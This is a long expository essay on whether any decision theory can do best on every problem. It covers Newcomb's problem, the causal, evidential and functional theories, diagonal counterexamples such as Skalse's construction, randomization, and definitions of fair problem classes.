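# Can one decision theory do best on every problem? Impossibility arguments, symmetry and simplicity

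## What would it mean for one decision theory to beat all the others?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well, given what one wants and believes. For most everyday choices, the main theories agree that one should take the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The theories disagree when somebody else has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the late 1960s, and some have hoped to settle the argument by finding one theory that does better than its rivals on every problem.

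A decision problem consists of a set of available acts and a rule that determines the payoff. The payoff may depend on the act alone or also on another party's forecast of the act. A decision theory is a rule that takes the description of a decision problem and recommends an act or a probability mix of acts, such as going left if a coin lands heads and right if it lands tails.

### Newcomb's problem

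Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has since left. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

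Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in box B. If the chance that it is full is q, taking box B alone has an expected payoff of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, so she takes both whatever q is.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news. If an agent learns that she has left the $1,000 behind, box B is 99% likely to be full, and her expected payoff is $990,000. If she learns that she has taken both boxes, box B is 1% likely to be full, and her expected payoff is $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore one-boxes. With these sums, she would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%, assuming it was equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

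Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT). A follower of FDT treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would bring about the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of this function, so if the function outputs "one-box", the model does too, and the million is probably there. Two related theories are timeless decision theory (TDT), which came earlier, and updateless decision theory (UDT), whose followers pick a whole policy from the standpoint they had before seeing any evidence and then stick to it. Followers of all three theories choose as if they were fixing the output of their own decision procedure or policy, and they all one-box.

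On Newcomb's problem alone, EDT and FDT look alike. The smoking lesion problem separates them. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of CDT smokes, since smoking cannot give her the lesion. A follower of standard EDT abstains, because smoking would be bad news about her health. A follower of FDT smokes, on the grounds that a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of her decision. (Some refined versions of EDT recommend smoking as well, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that these versions also two-box in Newcomb's problem.)

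### Four ways to keep score

Let V(T, P) be the expected payoff to a follower of theory T on problem P. In Newcomb's problem, V is $11,000 for CDT and $990,000 for EDT. The payoff has to be expected rather than actual so that luck doesn't count. If someone stakes her savings on a long shot and wins, that doesn't make her decision theory better.

Theory T *dominates* a class of problems if V(T, P) is at least V(S, P) for every rival S and every problem P in the class. Textbooks also use the word for acts. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it brings $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty. But a theory that recommends one-boxing has a higher V there than one that recommends two-boxing, so dominance between acts can conflict with dominance between theories.

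The table below compares CDT with standard EDT on three problems. For the smoking lesion, it assumes that half the population has the lesion, and that 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get the cancer. A person's decision theory doesn't affect whether she has the lesion, so followers of both theories have a 50% chance of escaping the cancer. That chance is worth $500,000, and those who smoke get an additional $1,000.

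| Problem | V for CDT | V for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice between $100 and $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Smoking lesion | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Average with equal weights | $170,733 | $496,733 |

Neither CDT nor EDT dominates the other here, because each loses a row. If they are the only candidates, both are *undominated*, which means that no rival does at least as well on every problem and better on at least one. FDT would score $200, $990,000 and $501,000, the better of the two figures in every row, so both are dominated once FDT is included. But dominating them on these problems takes little theory, since a fixed list of answers, "take the $200, leave box A, smoke", would score exactly as well as FDT.

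EDT *leads on average* by a wide margin if the three problems count equally, but any such lead depends on a view about which problems matter and how much. EDT earns $979,000 more than CDT on Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less on the smoking lesion, so CDT moves ahead once lesion cases carry more than 979 times the weight of Newcomb cases. That weighting is not obviously unreasonable. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz remarks that situations like Newcomb's practically never arise in worlds like ours, though he also reports that defenders of EDT think lesion cases would have to be highly unusual.

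The last standard is *making the best choice given one's options*. It compares what each chooser got with what she could have had in her situation when she chose. A follower of CDT who faces an empty box B could have had $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. A follower of EDT who faces a full box B could have had $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000. On a causal reading of "could have had", followers of CDT make the best choice in every row of the table, including the row where they end up $979,000 behind.

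Dominance is considerably more demanding than the other three. It requires a theory to do at least as well as every rival on every problem in the class, so a single loss refutes a claim of dominance, however well the theory does elsewhere and however foolish the rival. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks the alphabetically first act. The rule does badly almost everywhere, but a predictor could reward exactly the people who follow it and punish everyone else, and on that problem it beats CDT, EDT and FDT. One may want to exclude such a problem as unfair, because it rewards people for their decision procedure rather than for what they choose, but as long as it stays in the class, no other theory dominates.

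Even without rigging of this kind, it can be impossible to do best in every case. *How can we compare decision theories?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows an example from game theory, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. One opponent always defects, so any strategy that ever cooperates against it does worse than it could have. Another, called Grim, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. A strategy that opens with a defection against Grim loses the benefits of mutual cooperation for the whole game. Every strategy must open with one move or the other, so every strategy falls short against at least one of these opponents. The author then asks whether decision theories are in the same position, and suggests that one could use any theory's own recommendations to construct a problem on which it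 loses.

Being undominated, by contrast, is too weak a standard, because too many theories meet it. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) make a parallel point about strategies in *Winning isn't enough*. Many of the classic arguments for Bayesian decision making, in which one assigns precise probabilities and maximizes expected utility, start from a principle everyone can accept, which is to avoid any course of action that is certain to leave you worse off than some alternative. But these arguments show only that a person who avoids sure losses behaves *as if* she had some set of probabilities and some utility function. They do not determine which probabilities, and they do not require her to calculate with any. A great many policies therefore pass the test. Even someone whose probabilities are only vague ranges can avoid sure losses, by ruling out the plans that are worse on every probability assignment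 she allows and then choosing among the rest on other grounds.

### Are payoffs the right test?

V measures a theory by what happens to the people who follow it. Many philosophers think this is the wrong way to judge a theory of rational choice, and the disagreement is nearly as old as Newcomb's problem.

The case for payoffs began as a taunt: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? One-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, and everybody involved can see this coming. Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), puts the argument in its general form: CDT is inadequate because it leads agents to decisions that foreseeably leave them less well off than agents who decide in some other way. The word "foreseeably" matters. Any good gambler can have a bad night, but the causal decision theorist walks into the room expecting to come out with less than the evidential decision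 theorist next to her. (Bales himself thinks that the argument fails to settle the debate.)

Two-boxers answer that they never had a chance at the million. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis says that when he and his fellow two-boxers came to choose, there were no millions available, because the riches had gone to people who would choose irrationally. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had likewise concluded in 1978 that if a good predictor pays richly for predicted irrationality, the irrational will end up rich. That would be a fact about the predictor and would not change what is rational to choose. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a causal decision theorist called Chloe gives what may be the most persuasive short version. She tells her one-boxing friend that the comparison isn't fair, because the friend had more money in front of her. Among people who faced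 boxes with the same contents, the two-boxer always gets exactly $1,000 more.

Rationality can be bad for a person. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post about a dispute between the philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier, describes a hypothetical demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a minimal baseline. Anyone in that world would want to fall below the baseline, but it doesn't follow that being rational means falling below it.

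One-boxers have a good argument that Newcomb's predictor is unlike this demon. The demon responds to how people think, whereas the predictor responds only to which boxes they will take, so a person can get the million by predictably leaving box A alone, for any reason or none. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Preston Greene (2018) argues that two-boxers can therefore say that the predictor rewards an act which happens to be irrational, which he thinks is all that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis meant. But they can't say that she rewards people *for* irrationality, since irrationality is not a condition for payment. If they hold that acts should be judged by their effects, he argues, they should accept that rational people end up poorer and stop trying to play this down.

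Lewis asked whether one-boxers must at least grant that a predictor *could* arrange for irrational choices to pay. He concluded, with regret, that they need not, and he did not claim to have won the argument. In his proof, a predictor announces that from now on he will leave the million only for a choice that is irrational according to EDT. This policy contradicts itself in all three possible cases. If the irrational choice is one-boxing, the million goes to one-boxers and the subject knows it, so one-boxing becomes the best news she could get and EDT recommends it. If it is two-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason. If EDT is indifferent, neither choice is irrational, so nobody gets the million. Two-boxing is then better by the sure $1,000, so EDT is not indifferent.

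So a follower of CDT can foresee that the choice her theory rules out will earn more, but a follower of EDT never can. One-boxers can consistently keep taunting two-boxers, and two-boxers can consistently ignore them, which is why Lewis called the dispute a standoff. But the proof covers only predictors who reward a choice. If a predictor rewards or punishes people for the theory they follow, as in the alphabet example, a follower of EDT who is sure which theory she follows learns nothing about her reward from her choice, so no contradiction arises.

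Greene tries to resolve the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers by asking what is being tested. He compares decision theory to pharmacology, where a researcher varies the treatment, controls for everything else and records the effect. In Newcomb's problem, one could vary either the act or the decision theory that people use. If one varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes constant, two-boxing yields an extra $1,000. If one varies the decision theory and has an accurate predictor fill the boxes, the groups whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1 million and the other groups tend to get $1,000. Both experiments are causal, and neither result is in doubt. On Greene's view, the two camps disagree about which independent variable to use, and their long argument over the right definition of expected utility has been a distraction.

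His reason for putting theories on trial seems to me the best argument on the side of payoffs.

Poor abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals. Once these are equal for everyone, it would be odd if being rational also held her back. Greene holds these factors equal in his experiments. Everyone's beliefs match the real chances, everyone has enough time and brainpower, and no payoff refers to a decision theory by name. He argues that a demon who kills followers of CDT is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who received a flu treatment would not show that the treatment fails.

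However, the taunt does not vindicate EDT. Greene considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Followers of both CDT and EDT take both boxes once they can see the contents. The predictor expects this, so both groups tend to end up poor. In the smoking lesion, changing a person's theory does not affect her chance of cancer, so a theory that recommends abstaining does worse because it only deprives her of the pleasure of smoking. Greene's approach has its own difficulty, because the experiment has to start at the point where a person can adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory cannot have influenced it, and Greene concedes that one would then be testing whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality.

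Schwarz instead questions whether one group "does better" at all. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people threatens to ruin you unless you pay him $1. Among people who are blackmailed, followers of CDT pay the dollar, while followers of FDT refuse and are ruined. Followers of FDT may still do better over their whole lives, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who won't pay. An engineer designing an agent would care about the lifetime results. Schwarz thinks it is more adequate to compare theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and he expects selfish followers of CDT to do better on that test. But he adds in a January 2019 comment that he cannot prove his test is more adequate.

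It is hard to see how anyone could compare decision theories by a neutral standard. Clifton and DiGiovanni cite an argument by Caspar Oesterheld that intuitions about who wins a given problem are not an objective measure of performance. Newcomb's problem illustrates the difficulty. An evidential decision theorist calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A causal decision theorist holds the contents of box B constant and calculates that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Each theory defines expected payoff differently and does best by its own definition. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post, concludes that there is no well-defined fact about which theory is better, and compares the debate to one about the best programming language.

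Choosing V(T, P) as the measure is therefore not neutral. It means running many followers of T through P and averaging their payouts, which is Greene's experiment with theories as the variable. A causal decision theorist can reject this measure without making an arithmetic mistake, and accepting it doesn't show that one theory beats all the others. Greene requires only that a successful theory have the best *average* payout over the problems under study. He suspects that no theory does best on every one of them, even after excluding problems that single out a theory by name.

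## How can a losing problem be built for any decision theory?

The easiest way to make a theory lose is to pay agents according to the theory they follow, as in the alphabet example. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post by drnickbone, describes another case, called Discrimination. A predictor presents the two boxes from Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in box A. She leaves box B empty if the agent follows timeless decision theory (TDT) and puts $1 million in it otherwise. An agent that follows TDT can get at most $1,000, while any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

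If the rule names a different theory, that theory loses instead. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that FDT is just as vulnerable, since a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT, or only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They conclude that no theory can outperform all others in every setting.

Few people count this against the losing theory. In Discrimination, the follower of TDT takes both boxes and gets all the money in the room, so better advice could not have helped her, even though she ends up with less than everyone else. One commenter under the post distinguishes winning as much as possible, as she does, from winning the most out of all possible agents.

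Drnickbone designed two further problems to show that TDT can lose even when the payoff depends only on what people choose.

### Two problems for timeless decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that two followers of TDT would cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. He also claims that, on a large class of problems, followers of CDT and EDT would choose to imitate a follower of TDT if they could. Drnickbone looked for cases where a follower of TDT would have reason to envy followers of CDT or EDT.

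In Problem 1, the predictor has already simulated an agent running TDT on this problem. She put $1 million in box B if the simulated agent one-boxed and left it empty if the agent two-boxed. Box A holds $1,000 either way. She tells the real agent all this, but not what the simulated agent chose.

A follower of TDT reasons that her decision and the simulated one come from the same computation, so they must match. If she takes both boxes, so did the simulated agent, and she gets $1,000. If she takes only box B, she gets $1 million, so she one-boxes. A follower of CDT can work out that the simulated TDT agent one-boxed, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The gap would be much bigger if box A held $999,000. The follower of TDT would still one-box for $1 million, and the follower of CDT would get $1,999,000.

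The predictor in this problem never examines the real agent, so the boxes hold the same $1,001,000 for everyone. An agent that follows TDT leaves some of it behind, and it can't complain, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that other agents had more money in front of them.

Some commenters think that Problem 1 is just Discrimination in disguise. One of them imagines TDT-prime, a program identical to TDT except for some irrelevant difference, such as a comment in its source code. If TDT-prime can see the simulated program, it can tell that it is not the simulated agent, take both boxes safely and collect $1,001,000. Drnickbone answers that TDT-prime has a losing problem of its own, in which the predictor simulates TDT-prime. There may also be a price for treating such small differences as important, since programs that do so might stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma.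 (Other commenters think a careful design could avoid this.)

A variant from the same discussion treats the two theories more evenly. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The CDT agent two-boxes, so box B is full only when the coin selects TDT. On average, a one-boxer gets $500,000 and a two-boxer gets $501,000, so CDT does better. The TDT agent cannot get $501,000 by two-boxing too, because then the simulated agent would two-box whichever way the coin landed, and everyone would get $1,000.

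One commenter argues that following CDT is still a stupid mistake in this variant, because if CDT recommended one-boxing too, box B would always be full and its followers would get $1 million. That seems right, but TDT still isn't dominant, even if its rival gains only because other people choose sensibly.

Problems 1 and 2 both lead to an infinite regress if the predictor always tells the truth. She must have told the simulated agent that she had already run a simulation, which requires an earlier simulation, and so on. The usual fix is for her to say that the listener may be the simulated agent. A follower of TDT then can't tell whether she is choosing for herself or determining the contents of somebody else's boxes, while a follower of CDT knows that she is real. Some commenters conclude that the two agents face different problems, and Skalse later made this reply more precise.

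Problem 2 has ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1 million. The agent may take only one. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent on the problem and put the money in the box that this agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she used the one with the lowest number.

The follower of TDT has at most a 10% chance of winning. Her probabilities of taking the ten boxes add up to 100%, so at least one must be 10% or lower. The money is in the box she is least likely to take, so her chance of winning is the probability that she takes that box. Suppose she takes box 1 with 19% probability and each of the others with 9%. Boxes 2 to 10 tie for the lowest probability, the money goes into box 2, and she wins 9% of the time. Her best policy is to take each box with equal probability, which gives her a 10% chance of winning and an expected payoff of $100,000.

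But then all ten boxes tie and the money goes into box 1. A follower of CDT or EDT can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. With a hundred boxes, a follower of TDT would win at most 1% of the time, while a follower of CDT or EDT would still always win.

The argument does not depend on TDT. As another commenter points out, the predictor can simulate an agent running any theory, and a rival with enough computing power can run the same simulation to find the money. Some theories may not give an answer. Drnickbone suspects that a CDT agent facing the version built around CDT would get stuck in a loop trying to work out what the simulated agent does.

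*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) proves a closely related theorem without comparing two theories. It divides an agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs by the rules of probability, and a decision system, which picks the act. The epistemic system is never completely certain what the decision system will do. The agent chooses one of n opaque boxes. A predictor knows the probability the epistemic system assigns to each choice, and puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box with a probability of 1/n or less. There is always such a box, since n probabilities that add up to 1 can't all exceed 1/n.

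The epistemic system can work out where the prize is, but it assigns a probability of at most 1/n to the decision system choosing that box. With ten boxes, the agent is at least 90% sure she will choose the wrong one. Hoang concludes that picking the act with the best expected reward, given that one picks it, is a property a decision may or may not have, rather than a procedure anyone can guarantee to carry out.

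He also explains how AIXI, an idealized learning agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, escapes the theorem. AIXI always picks the act with the highest expected reward. It can do so because its mathematical framework assumes that the reward for an act doesn't depend on how likely AIXI was to choose it, which rules out the predictor's trick. An agent that is part of the world it acts in can't rely on this assumption, since somebody else in that world could study it and set the rewards accordingly.

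### Skalse's general construction

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a simpler method that needs neither simulated agents nor a prediction of what the real agent will do. For any theory XDT, he constructs a problem called DP(XDT), in which the agent may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $2,000 if XDT does not permit taking it, and nothing if XDT does. The agent knows all this.

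Skalse assumes that an acceptable theory always permits at least one act. That leaves three cases.

| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of XDT gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits only one box, the rival theory YDT can simply reverse the recommendation, and its followers end up $1,000 ahead.

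The argument is weaker when XDT permits either box. The opaque box is then empty, so YDT recommends the transparent one. A follower of XDT who takes the opaque box with probability q gets (1 − q) × $1,000 on average, which is less than the rival's $1,000 unless q is zero. But XDT allows her to make q zero, in which case she ties with the rival and nobody can do better. The proof therefore shows only that following XDT does not *guarantee* doing as well as everyone else. (Skalse makes the same concession, but he describes the follower who avoids losing as taking a full opaque box. By his own rule, that box is empty whenever XDT permits taking it.) If a theory recommends one definite act or one definite probability mix, its follower cannot avoid doing worse than the rival on average. She misses $2,000 in the opaque box if q is zero, and she sometimes takes an empty box if q is above zero.

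Whoever sets up the boxes needs to know what XDT recommends, but not who will be choosing. Unlike in Discrimination, the contents are the same for everyone, and the payoff depends only on which box they take. DP(XDT) is also harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, where one can doubt whether anybody could predict people so well. DP(XDT) only requires someone to compute what XDT recommends, and Skalse argues that this must be possible if anyone is to follow the theory at all. If the recommendation also depends on the agent's prior beliefs, he builds those beliefs into the rule for the opaque box.

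Problems of this kind are called *diagonal*, after a method of proof that Georg Cantor made famous. In a grid with a row for each theory T and a column for each problem DP(T), in the same order, each theory meets its own problem on the diagonal. The rule for filling the opaque box ensures that every theory has some rival that can beat it on that problem. A theory may still do well away from the diagonal. For example, a follower of XDT who faces DP(YDT) can work out what YDT permits and take the better box.

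Adding an exception to a theory can fix its result in one losing problem, but another losing problem can then be built for the amended theory. Suppose XDT recommends the transparent box in DP(XDT), so its followers get $1,000. Let XDT+ recommend the opaque box in DP(XDT) and agree with XDT everywhere else. Its followers get $2,000, because the contents of the opaque box still depend on what XDT recommends. In DP(XDT+), however, the contents depend on what XDT+ recommends. The exception does not apply there, and if XDT+ recommends either box, the other is worth $1,000 more. Adding an exception for DP(XDT+) would produce XDT++, which has its own losing problem, DP(XDT++).

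A commenter on drnickbone's post compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true sentence unproved. One can add that sentence as an axiom, but the larger set will leave another true sentence unproved. Similarly, the commenter argues, no computable theory can contain an instruction to do the right thing on every problem of this kind. An agent could escape only if it could compute things that the predictor cannot. Later work built such problems inside provability logic, the mathematics of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

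Another commenter thinks such examples teach very little, because no strategy helps against an all-powerful being determined to defeat it. That may be true of drnickbone's predictor, but DP(XDT) needs only somebody who can apply the theory. A player who stubbornly makes a fixed demand in a bargaining game can also make a sophisticated agent do worse than a crude one, without any sabotage.

### Choosing at random

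If a predictor puts the money where she expects you not to look, the natural response is to become unpredictable. One commenter describes a two-box game in which the predictor simulates you once and puts $100 in the box the simulated agent did not take. An agent who always makes the same choice never wins. An agent who tosses a fair coin wins half the time, if her toss is independent of the simulated one. No rival can do better, because the money is equally likely to be in either box. People use this strategy when they pick the combination for a safe, or an escape route that someone might be guarding.

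The predictor must be unable to foresee how the coin lands. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in the case of Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and Death has perfectly predicted where he will be. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to him. Choosing by a method that seems random to him but isn't would be useless, because Death can predict the result. A truly random coin would give him an even chance of survival.

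Even so, they argue that a follower of CDT would refuse to pay $1 for the truly random coin. He treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he acts as if he already had at least an even chance of escaping Death without the coin. So randomizing can be a good idea even if not every theory recommends it.

In Problem 2, drnickbone's predictor defeats randomizing by putting the money in the box that the TDT agent is least likely to take. She looks at the agent's probabilities, so she does not need to know which box it takes on any particular occasion. When the agent makes all ten probabilities equal, the tie goes to box 1, and everybody, including the agent, can work out that the money is there. But if the agent became more likely to take box 1 than the others, the money would be in a different box.

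This trick depends on the predictor being able to recognize an exact tie. A commenter suggests making the predictor estimate the probabilities by running the simulation many times. Random variation would then make one box look slightly less popular, so the money could end up in any of them, and a rival would have no better chance than the follower of TDT. Drnickbone replies that the predictor could analyze the program and prove that the probabilities are equal. If she can't find a proof, she could treat them as equal when a billion runs show no significant difference. The follower of TDT might then win very slightly more than 10% of the time, presumably by favoring box 1 too little for the predictor to detect.

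Randomizing helps even less under Skalse's rule, since the opaque box is empty if XDT permits any chance of taking it. A softer rule would fill the box only if a single simulated run of XDT doesn't take it. If XDT takes the opaque box with probability q, that box then holds $2,000 with probability 1 − q. A follower of XDT has an expected payoff of $1,000 + $1,000q − $2,000q², which is highest at $1,125, when q is 25%. But a rival who always takes the opaque box then expects $1,500. To prevent any rival from doing better, XDT must raise q to 50%, which makes both boxes worth $1,000 on average but leaves its own followers expecting $125 less.

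### Are the two agents facing the same problem?

Skalse suggests that followers of XDT and YDT may face different problems even when they stand in front of identical boxes. A follower of XDT who knows which theory she follows can reason that she would take the opaque box only if XDT permitted it, in which case the box would be empty. A follower of YDT cannot infer this from her own choice, so the two agents have different beliefs about what each act would show about the box's contents.

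He distinguishes three ways two situations can be equivalent. They are *physically equivalent* if they have the same states and available acts, and the acts lead to the same consequences with the same value. They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents observe the same things before they choose. They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. Followers of XDT and YDT who face DP(XDT) are in situations that are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. If only epistemic equivalence makes two problems the same, no rival has beaten XDT on the same problem, and the proof fails.

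But this would also disqualify many comparisons on Newcomb's problem. Suppose a follower of EDT and a follower of CDT each know their own theory. The EDT follower can foresee that she will one-box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full, while the CDT follower can foresee that she will two-box, so she is 99% sure that it is empty. Because their beliefs differ, they are not facing the same problem, and we can no longer compare EDT's $990,000 with CDT's $11,000. The comparison would be valid only if neither could predict her own choice. Two-boxers may welcome this, but defenders of FDT have more to lose, because FDT's winnings on Newcomb's problem are one of their main arguments against CDT.

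Taken literally, epistemic equivalence rules out even more than Skalse mentions. Suppose one theory recommends taking $200 and another recommends taking $100. Followers who know their own theories have different beliefs about what they are about to do, so they do not assign the same probability to every proposition. By this standard, the theory that recommends $100 does not lose to the one that recommends $200.

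A narrower standard might do better, one that requires agents to agree only on how likely a box is to be full given each act they might choose. In Newcomb's problem, followers of both CDT and EDT can accept that box B is 99% likely to be full if they one-box and 1% likely if they two-box, so the standard would still allow us to compare the two theories. In drnickbone's Problem 1, a follower of TDT thinks that box B is empty if she two-boxes, and a follower of CDT thinks that it is full whatever she does, so the standard would rule out comparing those theories. But EDT uses these same probabilities to evaluate acts, so a causal decision theorist could object that the standard builds her opponent's view into the definition of a problem.

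Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes the opposite approach to defining performance. He imagines a policymaker who could make a whole population follow one theory, for instance through education, and who asks which theory would give people the highest average payoff. In his model, changing people's theory may also change their beliefs, but he still counts the results as performance on the same problem. Someone who insisted on epistemic equivalence could not do this.

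On Newcomb's problem, the ranking depends on how much the policymaker's intervention would change the predictions. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if people follow CDT, minus the probability if they follow EDT. Sjölander shows that CDT does better if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts. A predictor who relied only on people's age, sex and education would make the same forecasts whichever theory they followed, so Δ would be zero and CDT would win by $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about followers of each theory, Δ is 0.98 and EDT keeps its lead of $979,000.

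By the same measure, DP(XDT) gives a cleaner comparison than Newcomb's problem does. The contents of the opaque box depend on what XDT recommends, not on which theory the people in front of it follow, so giving them a different theory changes only their choice. Anyone who accepts Sjölander's measure to keep the comparison on Newcomb's problem will find it hard to reject the comparison on DP(XDT).

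### Can XDT be right and still earn less?

One could also accept that XDT earns less in DP(XDT) but deny that it made a mistake, just as buying a lottery ticket is irrational even if the ticket wins. Skalse points out that this comparison does not quite fit because the agent, unlike a lottery buyer, has information that logically determines what is in the opaque box.

A better defense is that XDT's recommendation gives its followers the better of the two results it could bring about. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000. If it recommended the opaque box, that box would be empty and they would get nothing.

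This defense suits followers of FDT and TDT, who choose as if they were determining the output of their own theory, much better than it suits a follower of CDT. In Newcomb's problem, she can say that she made the best choice available, since the contents of the boxes did not depend on her act. By the same reasoning, if she takes the transparent box in DP(CDT) because CDT permits nothing else, she passed up $2,000 that she could have taken.

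Skalse adds that if XDT is right to take the transparent box, YDT is surely not wrong to take the opaque box and get $2,000. The rational act would then depend on which theory a person already follows, which would be odd when two people have the same information and the same boxes. He suspects that anyone who tried to explain this would end up saying that the two agents face different problems.

Even if the defense works, XDT does not dominate, because V(XDT, DP(XDT)) is $1,000 and V(YDT, DP(XDT)) is $2,000. Anyone who still hopes for a dominant theory needs a reason to exclude DP(XDT) from the class of problems.

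Yudkowsky and Soares see the same difficulty for FDT. They imagine having a copy of Fiona, their name for a follower of FDT, and punishing anyone who acts the same way as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, while followers of CDT or EDT might win it. They find it intuitively unfair to compare scores on that game. They think it would be fairer to compare how Fiona does when she must act differently from a copy of herself with how Carl, their follower of CDT, does when he must act differently from a copy of himself. But they admit they don't know how to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another in a principled and general way, or whether a matching problem always exists.

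## Is any theory best on every problem that rewards only choices?

The usual proposal for excluding problems that seem rigged against a theory is to keep only *fair* problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent chooses and not on how she came to choose it. This rule excludes Discrimination, where the predictor looks at which theory the agent follows. If it also excluded every diagonal problem, some theory might dominate the remaining class.

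### Where should the line go?

In his 2010 work on TDT, Yudkowsky sorts problems by what the payoff may depend on. In an *action-determined* problem, it depends on nothing about the agent except acts she has already performed. In a *decision-determined* problem, it may also depend on what sort of choice she makes in any decision she faces during the problem, even one she has not made yet. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the payoff depends on the agent's choice twice, once when the predictor fills box B and again when the agent takes the boxes.

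A problem can reward only choices and still involve chance. Suppose a predictor fills box B with 90% probability for anyone who is going to one-box. Some one-boxers will leave with nothing, but all of them had the same 90% chance, so the problem qualifies. Nozick's original version does not, because in a footnote he has the predictor leave box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. A person who one-boxes because of a coin toss then gets nothing, while a person who reasons her way to the same act gets the million.

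A problem may not be decision-determined even if everyone who made the same choice has so far had the same outcome. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day, but by coincidence only people with the first genotype have ever taken it. Anyone looking at past cases would think the outcome depends only on the choice of vaccine. But it also depends on genotype, so the problem is not decision-determined.

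*Fair problem class*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, defines a broader class of problems, in which payoffs can depend on the agent's choices and *policies* but not directly on its algorithm. This still excludes problems in which a predictor rewards people for following the alphabetical rule.

Including policies matters in a case called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she pays you $10,000 if you would have paid the $100 after heads. People who would pay gain $4,950 on average. But if the coin lands tails, your payoff depends on a decision you never face. Yudkowsky's definition excludes this case because it covers only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point.

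| Class of problems | What the payoff may depend on | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging | Theory it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-determined | Acts the agent has performed | Excluded | Excluded | CDT |
| Decision-determined | Also her choices in decisions she does face | Included | Excluded | TDT |
| Fair in Arbital's sense | Also her policy for situations that may never arise | Included | Included | UDT |

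One objection to the last column is that each theory's supporters have defined the class of problems so that their theory wins. A follower of CDT can't lose an action-determined problem if she knows how it works, but she does lose Newcomb's problem, which falls just outside that class. TDT's supporters include Newcomb's problem in their class, but counterfactual mugging falls just outside it. A follower of TDT would refuse to pay in that problem because she takes the result of the coin toss as given.

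Yudkowsky has two replies on behalf of the wider class. One is that the classes are nested. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, and there TDT gives the same advice as CDT. So TDT's supporters don't need to exclude any of the problems CDT is good at, while CDT's supporters do need to exclude some of the problems TDT is good at. (The same argument would favor UDT over TDT, and taken far enough it would let in Discrimination.)

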